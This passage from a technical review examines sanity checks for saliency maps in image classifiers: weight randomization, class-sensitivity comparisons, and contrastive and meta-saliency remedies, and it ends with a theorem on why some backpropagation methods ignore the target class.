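where $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of large and small activations. For a tenfold difference in size and equal numbers, this is about 3 per cent. If there are nine times as many small activations, it is still only about 9 per cent. Regions that strongly activate the trained layers will therefore usually dominate the output of the random layers too, even though the output itself is completely different. The proof covers a single neuron, and for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on examples.

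Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve even more. The team randomized one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, a network with many such connections, and found that the logits of all 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with their original values. The part of the LRP map that came through the skip connection hardly changed, and the whole map hardly changed either. Because the model had barely changed, a completely different map would have misrepresented it.

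These arguments explain why maps stay similar while part of the network is still trained. They do not explain why guided backpropagation maps stayed the same after Adebayo and colleagues randomized every layer, because no trained features were left. The occlusion test is also an imperfect standard. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring patches produces partly implausible images and that altering images in other ways would give different results.

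Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects a map at all, not to choose between two methods that both pass. In their preprint, they call the test inadequate for ranking methods. In the 2023 conference version, they warn more mildly against treating it as a primary criterion.

### Pictures with only one object

In an MNIST image, the digit is the only thing a map could sensibly highlight. A network with random weights may also respond mainly to the digit, so its map can look like the trained network's map and both can be right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) suspected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this had distorted the original results, and that ImageNet photographs might have a similar effect because they often show one centred object.

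They describe the problem as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the researchers use to compare maps. To isolate the effect of the model, they average over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big] \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the map of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original test corresponds to using only natural tasks, such as naming the digit. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks for which they knew what a correct map should highlight.

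In the simplest task, a network was trained to tell intact MNIST digits from digits with the bottom half deleted. The guided backpropagation maps of intact digits now differed clearly between the trained network and a network with random weights.

They then added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from the random network's.

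The last task used pairs of small ImageNet pictures. One picture in each pair came from a group of five classes that included espresso and bananas, and the other came from a second group of five that included baboons and payphones. The correct label was always the class from the first group. A ResNet18 trained on these pairs reached about 77 per cent accuracy. For an espresso paired with a baboon, its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for one with ordinary ImageNet training highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient gave similar results on these pairs and on the digits with shapes.

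The digits with added shapes provide the best evidence, because the image and the architecture stay the same while two trained networks rely on different objects. A method that only drew edges would have outlined both objects both times, so guided backpropagation does not always ignore the model. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and gave no similarity scores, and success on edited digits doesn't change the failure on bone X-rays. If both methods pass once the task changes, the test also can't help anyone choose between them, and Yona and Greenfeld suggest that passing may be too weak a condition to be useful.

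### Repaired versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test by randomizing layers from the input upwards, so that random layers do not sit on top of trained ones. They also proposed two scores, one that reduces noise in the maps and another that avoids comparing pairs of maps.

The Smooth test averages the maps of $N$ noisy copies of an image before comparing them:

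$$q = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i\right)$$

where $e_i$ and $\hat{e}_i$ are the maps of copy $i$ for the original and the randomized network, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. About 50 copies were enough for a stable result.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the averaging considerably increased the similarity scores of gradient-based methods, while the scores of guided backpropagation and a form of LRP hardly changed. Noise therefore accounted for only a small part of the gradient-based methods' advantage. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

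The Efficient test measures how disordered a map is. Hedström and colleagues expect a fully random network to produce a less informative map, with a more even spread of scores. They sort the scores into $B$ bins, let $p_i$ be the share of pixels in bin $i$, and compute the entropy and its relative rise:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

With four bins, for example, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.94. Equal shares give 1.39, which is 47 per cent higher. The test needs only two maps per image.

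By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best on every task. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a form of LRP ranked slightly below a baseline array of random numbers.

The entropy score avoids the problem with noise by ignoring where the attribution scores are in the image, which is the information that most people want from a map. If randomization moved the highlighted area from a dog to the sky without changing its size or brightness, the histogram would stay the same and the test would find no change.

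Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests were. They altered the images or the networks slightly, which should not change a good test's results, and then severely, which should. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 combinations of dataset, network and attribution methods. One of the new versions scored highest in every combination, but often by a small margin, and the highest score overall was 0.74.

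The team reports that the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so every method passes if any change counts as a pass. The test therefore cannot show which map to believe. To determine that, researchers need models whose reasoning they know.

### Tasks with a known right answer

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built such models from simple pictures. Each picture was a black square of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: the letter A or B, a box of 10 by 10 pixels and a box of 4 by 4. The researchers chose the rule that set the labels. Under one rule, an image belonged to class 1 if it contained the large box. Under a more complex rule, the class depended on the small box if the large box was present and on the letter if it was not.

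They trained networks on seven such rules and tested them on new images with every permitted combination of objects. Because they could generate images that differed in a single object, they could verify which objects affected the output. They then measured what share of a map's total attribution fell on the relevant objects and what share on the irrelevant ones. A map succeeded if the relevant objects received more than half.

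For the two simple rules, most methods averaged above one half, except the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and deconvolution. When the picture contained more objects, attribution shifted to objects the network did not use, although the rule had not changed.

For the five complex rules, the share on the relevant objects fell for every method. Except for one form of LRP on one rule, no method succeeded on all the combinations that included both relevant and irrelevant objects. Under the rule in which the large box determined what mattered, most methods did well when that box was absent, but all failed when it was present. Integrated gradients was among the best methods overall, yet its maps highlighted almost every object under every rule, so nobody could have used them to tell which rule a network followed. The worst-case results were even lower with photographs of baseball stadiums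 as backgrounds.

The gradient passed the 2018 tests but did poorly here, so a pass does not guarantee that a map finds the right object. However, the threshold of one half is strict for noisy maps. The large box takes up 2.4 per cent of the picture, so a map could give it ten times its proportional share of the attribution and still fail. Attribution that went to the wrong objects is a more serious failure.

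In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to distinguish photographs of 4,800 cats from photographs of 4,800 dogs. They used a translucent watermark as a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful link to it. In the confounded training data, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the balanced data, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the class. A third version of the data had no watermarks.

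The confounded networks learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on confounded test images but only 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced data scored 0.89 on both. If attribution maps reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in the confounded networks' maps.

Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. For all five methods and all three kinds of training, this ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not. The table compares the confounded and balanced networks. It gives the percentage of the variation in the ratio explained by the watermark's presence in the test image and by the training data.

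| Method | Watermark in the test image | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |
| Edge detector (no model) | 39% | 0% |
| Raw pixel values (no model) | 51% | 0% |

A network with balanced training may still process the watermark, for instance to subtract it from the picture underneath. Such a network isn't taking a shortcut, but its maps look almost the same as those of a network that is.

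To find out what the methods were responding to, the team reversed the colour encoding so that bright pixels had low values. The pictures stayed the same, and the networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less attribution when the watermark was present, as did integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. One would expect this from methods that multiply by the pixel value. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, as the edge detector did.

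A companion experiment changed the lightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. Every method except deconvolution attributed more to lightness when the images were brighter, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend more on a feature's visual salience, or how much it stands out, than on its relevance to the task. For the methods they tested, this is good evidence that a bright patch does not prove a network relies on that part of the image. The conclusion may not hold for all attribution methods, because the five tested did not include the gradient map or Grad-CAM, which had the best results in 2018. All the networks also had one standard convolutional design. Taking absolute values removed any difference in sign between the confounded and balanced networks, and Sundararajan and Taly had found that this kind of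 information matters.

### What a failure rules out

Most of these objections don't apply to a clear failure on a fully randomized network. Noise makes maps less alike, so it can produce a false pass but not a false failure. No trained layers are left to preserve the original features. Shared zeros and absolute values can still inflate the similarity, but researchers can check for both. If the two maps still match after those checks, a person looking at one cannot tell whether it came from the trained network or the random one.

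Such a failure applies to the images and network on which it occurred, as the digits with added shapes show. For those images and that network, it rules out the uses that Adebayo and colleagues listed, such as debugging. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, similarly justifies the test on the grounds that a map is probably generic if randomization does not change it.

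Passing the test shows much less than failing it. Random numbers pass without using the network, so a low similarity score does not even show that a method depends on the weights. The gradient depends on the weights and also passes, but it often missed the relevant object in simulations by Kim and colleagues. Nor is passing always necessary for a method to be faithful, because a faithful method can fail some versions of the test. If only the top layers are randomized, or if the picture contains a single object, the correct map may hardly change.

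*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) responds to the limits of comparing maps by adding a measurement to the usual protocol. The study treats LRP and the gradient as ways of routing relevance back from the output to the pixels, so that each method defines a probability distribution $\Pi$ over paths through the network. The map records only where the paths end. The new protocol keeps the cascade and the map comparison, but also calculates the Hellinger distance between the path distributions of two networks $A$ and $B$:

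$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta} \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

The sum runs over all paths $\zeta$. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common.

The distance rose sharply at the first randomized layer and then levelled off near the value for two random networks. The maps changed much less. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, maps from the study's version of LRP still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the original maps after full randomization, the highest of any method tested. Across individual images, map similarity and path distance were almost unrelated, with rank correlations no stronger than 0.19.

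The paths therefore depended on the weights even where the maps kept much of their structure. But in a deep network the distance can be large even when the distributions overlap heavily at each layer, because the total overlap shrinks with every layer. If the routing overlaps by 0.8 at each of 16 layers, the total overlap is $0.8^{16}$, or about 0.03, and the distance is 0.99. Users of the method still see only the map, and the study still counts the structure that survives there as a failure.

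## Comparing the maps for the most likely and least likely class

Unlike the two randomization tests, which change the network and keep the target class, the class sensitivity test changes only the target class and measures how much the map changes. Someone who wants to know why a network chose one label over another needs maps that differ between the two. Binder and colleagues' objection about trained layers beneath random ones does not apply here, because the network keeps all its weights, but noise in a method can still produce a false pass.

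Researchers had already noticed that several methods produced maps that looked the same for different classes. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues measured this similarity in *There and Back Again* (2020).

### How the test works

For an image $x$, take the class that the network predicts with the most confidence, $c_{\max}$, and the class that it predicts with the least, $c_{\min}$. Compute a map for each class with the same method, enlarge both maps to the size of the image, and calculate their rank correlation:

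$$\rho\big(M_{c_{\max}}(x),\; M_{c_{\min}}(x)\big)$$

One of the photographs in the paper is labeled "fence". The network's most likely class for it is the Cardigan Welsh corgi, and its least likely class is the black widow spider. The corgi map should highlight whatever looks like a corgi. The picture contains no spider, so the spider map should be uninformative, and there is no reason to expect the two maps to rank the pixels alike. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore want a correlation close to zero.

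Choosing the least likely class also avoids comparing near-duplicates. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Get Me Wrong* that a large set of classes contains many that overlap in meaning. Maps for two breeds of terrier may look alike for good reason, but the least likely class is rarely similar to the most likely one.

Rebuffi and colleagues ran the test on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class. They computed the maps at several depths of the network, since many methods can score positions in any layer's grid as well as pixels.

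### Which methods respond to the class

Two methods, guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation, had correlations close to 1 at every layer, which means their maps for the least likely class rank the pixels almost exactly as their maps for the most likely class do. Excitation backpropagation passes relevance down from the target logit through positive weights only. A contrastive version of it, which subtracts a map for the opposite of the target class, had the correlation closest to zero.

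The maps for the two classes were negatively correlated for Grad-CAM, the gradient summed over a layer's channels, and the sum of gradient times activation. All three methods add up signed contributions from different channels. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the network has learned opposed relationships between the two classes, so that features supporting one count against the other. These methods clearly respond to the target class, though that doesn't establish whether a negative score is as good as zero.

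How a method treats signs can also determine its score here. If the gradients for the two classes were exact opposites, maps that sum gradient times activation would have a correlation of −1, but maps that use only the length of the gradient vector would have a correlation of 1. NormGrad, which Rebuffi and colleagues propose in the same paper, ignores signs because it multiplies the length of the gradient vector by the length of the activation vector, which is the same for every class. They acknowledge that NormGrad is less class-selective than other methods and offer a variant that keeps only positive products.

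### Repeats with other data, and a problem with negative logits

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, repeated the comparison using Pearson correlation on VGG16 and ResNet50, with images from COCO and PASCAL VOC, another collection of everyday scenes. Guided backpropagation again did worst. Grad-CAM scored near or below zero, as did occlusion and RISE, two methods that treat the network as a black box. Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time, while RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the class score its masked image receives. Li and colleagues consider a low score necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

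Löffler and colleagues applied the test to time series such as sensor readings and compared the maps using cosine similarity. Grad-CAM was the most class-sensitive of nine methods, while integrated gradients and guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both classes. They suspect that the baseline biases integrated gradients and that the removal of negative signals biases guided backpropagation. They also warn that the score means little unless the method is faithful and passes the weight randomization test.

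Three of the six classification datasets that Löffler and colleagues use have only two classes, and the reasoning behind the test does not hold for them. With two classes, the least likely class is also the second most likely, and evidence against one class is evidence for the other, so Löffler and colleagues expect the two maps to be nearly inverted versions of each other. The same applies to any medical classifier that only separates "disease" from "no disease".

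Methods that start from the value of the logit have a further problem with the least likely class, because its logit is often negative. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) measured the distance between the maps for two classes and found that deep Taylor decomposition, a form of LRP, produced almost identical maps for some images. For the rest, the class with a negative logit had a map of zeros and the class with a positive logit did not, so the distance was large. That distance comes from the sign of the logit and does not show that the method located separate evidence for each class.

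Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) avoided the problem in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* by drawing their comparison classes from the 100 most likely, which kept the scores positive. On AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, LRP's maps for the three most likely classes were almost identical to one another and to a map for ten classes drawn at random from those 100.

### A random class

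*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen logit, using SSIM to measure their similarity on 200 ImageNet validation images.

Most modified backpropagation methods had an SSIM very close to 1 between the two maps, including deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and the common settings of LRP. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. They included DeepLIFT, the only modified backpropagation method in the study whose maps clearly changed. DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. For one photograph, LRP's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were so similar that subtracting one from the other left almost nothing. Sixt and colleagues trace the failures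 to a mathematical property of the backward pass that leaves the last layers with little influence on the map.

A random class is easy to choose and does not depend on the network's ranking, but its difficulty varies from image to image. Nearly 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so for a photograph of a dog the random class is another breed about 12 per cent of the time. The effect on an average over 200 images is too small to explain the gap between the two groups. The SSIM values are not comparable with rank correlations, so a method that scores 0.4 here could score anywhere from below zero to well above it in the test on VGG16.

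### The runner-up

People are more likely to ask why a network preferred a corgi to the second most likely class than why it preferred a corgi to a black widow spider. For each image, *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) computes maps for the two most likely classes and measures their top-$k$ overlap, with $k$ set to 5 per cent of the pixels.

A method passes on a given network if its median overlap is significantly below 50 per cent, with a $p$-value under 0.05 in a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the images by how far their overlap lies from 50 per cent, then checks whether the ranks of the images below 50 per cent add up to significantly more than the ranks of those above it.

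The threshold is lenient because a method can pass with nearly ten times the overlap expected by chance. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5 per cent is about 2,500 pixels, and two random sets of that size would share about 5 per cent of their pixels. The $p$-value does not show how far below the threshold a method falls. With hundreds of images, a median overlap of 48 per cent could be highly significant.

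The team sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those that the network classified correctly. They compared their own method, also called CASE, with Grad-CAM and four of its variants. Grad-CAM++ changes how the gradients are averaged, and LayerCAM gives each position its own weight. AblationCAM weights a feature map by how much the class score falls without it, and ScoreCAM weights it by the score of an image masked with that map. The table shows which methods passed on ImageNet. DenseNet appears twice because they tried two of its layers.

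| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| LayerCAM | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| AblationCAM | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| ScoreCAM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| CASE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ScoreCAM's pass on ResNet is somewhat suspect. In the sample images for that network, its maps for the two classes often look identical or are blank. A blank map has no highest-scoring pixels, so the software has to break ties to select some, and the overlap can be low just because of how it breaks them.

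### Why the layer matters in DenseNet

Williamson and colleagues retrained DenseNet-201 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with five different random seeds. Every method passed with every seed when they computed the maps at the last convolutional layer. At the final normalization layer, one step later and just before the classifier, four methods failed and only CASE and ScoreCAM still passed.

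The researchers explain this by the number of active channels. On average, fewer than 20 channels per class were active at the convolutional layer, compared with around 1,050 at the normalization layer and several hundred in the other networks. They conclude that DenseNet's last convolution encodes a few highly selective features, which the next layer blends with many others.

The design of DenseNet-201 suggests another explanation, which is that the maps may differ between classes because they leave out most of what the classes share. Each convolutional layer of this kind outputs only 32 channels, which the network joins to the outputs of earlier layers, and the classifier reads 1,920 channels in all. A map computed at such a layer therefore covers only a small part of the evidence behind the logit. Fewer than 20 active channels out of 32 is also not especially sparse. If this explanation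 is right, the normalization layer gives the fairer test, and DenseNet is no better than ResNet.

Grad-CAM's maps also depend on the layer in VGG16. Rebuffi and colleagues found that they were meaningful only at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM gives every position the same set of channel weights, so if the channels at an earlier layer respond to dogs and cats alike, the map cannot separate the two.

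### What each choice of second class makes easy or hard

Grad-CAM's results depend heavily on which class is compared with the most likely one. Its maps for the most and least likely classes were negatively correlated on VGG-16, yet it failed the runner-up test on VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of the same design. These findings are compatible because a method can produce different maps for a corgi and a spider and still highlight the same region for two breeds of dog.

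Comparing the maps for the most likely and least likely class is an easy test to pass, so a failure is serious. A method that gives the same map for both cannot explain why the network chose one over the other. A pass shows only that the method responds to large differences between logits. Comparing the most likely class with the runner-up is closer to the questions people ask, but failures are harder to interpret. If a picture contains a single dog, faithful maps for two breeds might both highlight its head and share well over half of their top pixels. Using a random class usually avoids both extremes, but the average then mixes easy and hard comparisons.

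Pictures with two different objects would make the runner-up test clearer, because correct maps for the two objects should highlight different places. Gu and colleagues used such pictures, including one with zebras and elephants, in which LRP highlighted both animals whichever was the target class.

### Contrastive backpropagation

One way to repair a method that highlights everything is to subtract what it would highlight anyway. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced excitation backpropagation together with a contrastive version. The basic method treats relevance as a probability. From a neuron $i$, it moves down to a neuron $j$ in the layer below with probability

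$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{a_j w_{ji}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{ki}^+}$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{ji}^+$ is the connecting weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two neurons with activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 1 and 2 would each receive half of the relevance.

For the contrastive version, Zhang and colleagues add an imaginary output for the opposite class, such as "non-elephant", by reversing the signs of the elephant logit's weights. If $P_0$ selects the target class, $P_1$ holds the probabilities for the top layer and $\bar{P}_1$ those for its reversed copy, the map is

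$$P_0 \,(P_1 - \bar{P}_1)\, P_2 \cdots P_{n-1}$$

with negative values set to zero at the end. At the top, the elephant and non-elephant signals go to different neurons, since each weight is positive in only one of the two versions. Further down, both signals reach many of the same neurons and cancel there. The subtraction takes place before the signal travels further, so one backward pass is enough.

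Zhang and colleagues evaluated the maps with the pointing game, which counts a hit when a map's highest value lies on the target object. On difficult PASCAL VOC images, where the target object was small and another kind of object was also present, the contrastive version raised accuracy from 55.1 to 66.8 per cent for VGG16 and from 60.4 to 72.3 per cent for GoogLeNet.

The contrastive version does worse when the map has to cover a whole object. When the team used GoogLeNet maps to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet pictures, the error rate was 38.7 per cent for the basic version and 57.0 per cent for the contrastive one, which usually marked only the most distinctive part. Contrast also doesn't work with every method. The absolute gradient is the same for a class and its opposite, so subtracting one map from the other gives zero everywhere.

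Gu and colleagues applied the same principle to LRP. They compute the target's map $R$ and a second map $R_{\text{dual}}$ for its opposite, and keep the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

The opposite of the target class is either the reversed output that Zhang and colleagues used or all the other classes, with the target's score spread evenly among them. Both versions separated the zebras from the elephants. Maps for similar classes remained similar, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge as a limit.

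They also replaced a small patch around each map's highest point with average pixel values and measured how far the network's output for the correct class fell. On VGG16, the drop was 0.371 for LRP and 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation produced the largest drop, 0.448, although it barely responds to the class. Most ImageNet pictures show one main object, so a method can do well on this measure by highlighting that object, regardless of the target class.

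Sixt and colleagues object that subtracting the maps does not fix the underlying fault, because the two LRP maps are still nearly identical and the contrastive map is just the tiny difference between them. They accept that contrastive excitation backpropagation improves class sensitivity, but argue that adding fully connected layers would make the maps insensitive again. A contrastive method's good score on one network therefore may not hold for another.

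### An extra training step

Rebuffi and colleagues proposed a remedy called meta-saliency, which works with any method based on backpropagation. Before computing a map, they train the network for one small step towards the target class. If the target is the least likely class, this step should disrupt the pattern the network would otherwise produce, so that the map no longer resembles the one for the most likely class.

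The derivation starts from the usual training loss $\ell(\theta)$ for the image and the target class, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The new loss is the value of $\ell$ after one step of size $\epsilon$ down the gradient. For small $\epsilon$, it is approximately

$$L(\theta) = \ell\big(\theta - \epsilon \nabla \ell(\theta)\big) \approx \ell(\theta) - \epsilon\, \|\nabla \ell(\theta)\|^2$$

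Differentiating gives

$$\nabla L(\theta) \approx \nabla \ell(\theta) - 2\epsilon\, H\, \nabla \ell(\theta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. That matrix is far too large to compute for a deep network, but only its product with the gradient is needed, and a difference between two gradients approximates this product:

$$H\, \nabla \ell(\theta) \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(\theta) - \nabla \ell\big(\theta - h \nabla \ell(\theta)\big)}{h}$$

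With $h = 2\epsilon$, the terms in $\nabla \ell(\theta)$ cancel and leave

$$\nabla L(\theta) \approx \nabla \ell(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta - 2\epsilon \nabla \ell(\theta)$$

The procedure therefore amounts to one training step of size $2\epsilon$, followed by an ordinary map of the updated network. It needs one more forward and backward pass than an ordinary map alone. *NormGrad* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2019) applied an earlier version to a single method. That version needed four passes in total and made little difference for pictures without a strong competing class.

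With $\epsilon = 0.001$, meta-saliency weakened the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes in nearly all methods. In the fence example, the spider map became more random.

The two maps now come from different networks, and the training step changes one more than the other. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the training signal at the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the target class. If the network gives "corgi" a probability of 0.9, the signal is roughly ten times as large for "spider" as for "corgi", so the step changes the network much more before the second map is computed. A lower correlation between the maps may partly reflect this larger change rather than a better account of what the original network used.

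### Removing the evidence that classes share

CASE builds the contrast into Grad-CAM. From a table of the network's past mistakes on validation images, it selects the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It then averages their gradients with respect to the last layer's activations and removes that direction from the target's gradient. If $\gamma$ is the target's gradient and $\bar{\gamma}$ the average for the confused classes, the remainder is

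$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar{\gamma} \rangle}{\|\bar{\gamma}\|^2}\, \bar{\gamma}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As in Grad-CAM, the remainder weights the activations, and a ReLU removes negative values.

Suppose there are two channels, and the target gradient is (3, 1) and the average is (1, 1). The remainder is then (1, −1). The second channel raises the target's logit, but CASE counts it as evidence against the target. The map therefore shows what favours this class over its rivals and can hide features that the network used to reach its decision.

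If the two gradients pointed in the same direction, nothing would remain. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found no such case. Using one, five or ten confused classes instead of three made little difference. The method requires a validation set and several extra gradient computations per map. The researchers did not compare it experimentally with contrastive LRP.

CASE was the only method to pass the runner-up test in every setting, but its design almost guarantees this result. Suppose that two classes are each other's only confused class and that their gradients have a cosine similarity of $c$. CASE removes each gradient's component along the other, and the remainders have a cosine similarity of exactly $-c$. A similarity of 0.9 thus becomes −0.9, and the ReLU then leaves different regions in the two maps. With three confused classes, the similarity is not exactly $-c$, but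 the gradients still tend to become opposed. Low overlap is therefore only a weak sign that CASE has found distinct evidence for each class.

In a second, more independent check, Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5 per cent of pixels from each image and measured how far the network's confidence in its prediction fell. On DenseNet and ResNet, CASE did not differ significantly from any other method. On ConvNeXt, confidence fell by 0.205 with CASE, significantly more than with AblationCAM and LayerCAM (about 0.17 each).

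On VGG, two methods beat CASE. LayerCAM caused a drop of 0.154 and ScoreCAM 0.147, compared with 0.132 for CASE. Williamson and colleagues report that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE, but its drop was only 0.102, significantly smaller than CASE's. Their explanation for the first two results is that removing features the classes share can lower confidence more than removing distinctive ones, even though the shared features don't help to tell the classes apart.

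## Why some methods ignore the model or the class

Excitation backpropagation and guided backpropagation both produce nearly identical maps for a network's most and least likely class. In excitation backpropagation, repeated averaging erases the class information before the backward pass reaches the pixels. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so its backward pass nearly reconstructs the input image. Grad-CAM maps depend on the class at the last convolutional layer but not at earlier layers, because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions.

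### Products of non-negative matrices

Excitation backpropagation divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below in proportion to their positive contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition uses the same rule for layers that follow a ReLU, and so does the form of LRP that ignores negative contributions ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$). Its usual name is the $z^+$-rule. The shares for one layer form a matrix $Z^+$ with no negative entries. Each column holds the shares from one neuron of the upper layer and adds up to 1. The map for a target class is the product of all these matrices and a vector $v$, which holds the target logit and is zero elsewhere:

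$$M = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, v$$

Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of this kind approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose columns all point in the same direction. Such a matrix has the form $c\gamma^T$, and multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives

$$(c\gamma^T)\,v = (\gamma^T v)\,c$$

The pattern $c$ is the same for every class, and only the number $\gamma^T v$ in front of it depends on $v$. The last layer can therefore change the scale or the sign of the map, but not which pixels stand out. Software usually normalizes maps before displaying them, which removes the change in scale. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer, the map sometimes turned into its negative, so they also compared the inverted map with the original and kept the higher SSIM.

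A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Take four layers with two neurons each and the following shares:

$$Z_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix},\quad Z_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},\quad Z_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},\quad Z_4 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.5 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Product | First column | Second column | Cosine similarity of the columns |
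|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_1$ | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.605 |
| $Z_1 Z_2$ | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.35, 0.65) | 0.883 |
| $Z_1 Z_2 Z_3$ | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.989 |
| $Z_1 Z_2 Z_3 Z_4$ | (0.4875, 0.5125) | (0.465, 0.535) | 0.999 |

If both logits are 1, the columns of the last product are the maps for the two classes. The classes start from the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) but end with almost the same map. Randomizing the top layer also makes little difference, because both maps must lie between (0.525, 0.475) and (0.45, 0.55) whatever shares replace $Z_4$.

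This happens because each multiplication replaces the columns with weighted averages of the previous ones. More generally, the columns of the first non-negative matrix span a cone, and non-negative combinations of them stay inside it. Each further matrix gives a narrower cone within the previous one, until only a single direction is left.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ of bounded size that converges to a limit. (If the matrices have different sizes, those of each size must converge.) Provided that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles to each other,

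$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c\gamma^T$$

To prove this, Sixt and colleagues track the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns of the product. The cosine cannot decrease, because new columns stay inside the old cone, and it cannot exceed 1, so it converges. They then show that, outside the excluded cases, a limit below 1 leads to a contradiction.

The identity matrix shows why the exclusions are necessary, because its columns stay at right angles however many times it is multiplied by itself. Similarly, 1 by 1 convolutions mix the channels at each position but never mix positions, so relevance converges only within each position. Larger filters overlap, so they mix neighbouring positions and produce some convergence across the image, though more slowly than fully connected layers, which meet the theorem's conditions.

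Negative entries can prevent convergence. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

rotates every vector by 45 degrees and stretches it, so repeated multiplication never brings its columns closer together. The gradient is also a product of matrices with entries of both signs, and it does not converge to rank 1. Nor does the basic form of LRP, which is equivalent to gradient times input in a ReLU network.

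### How fast real networks converge

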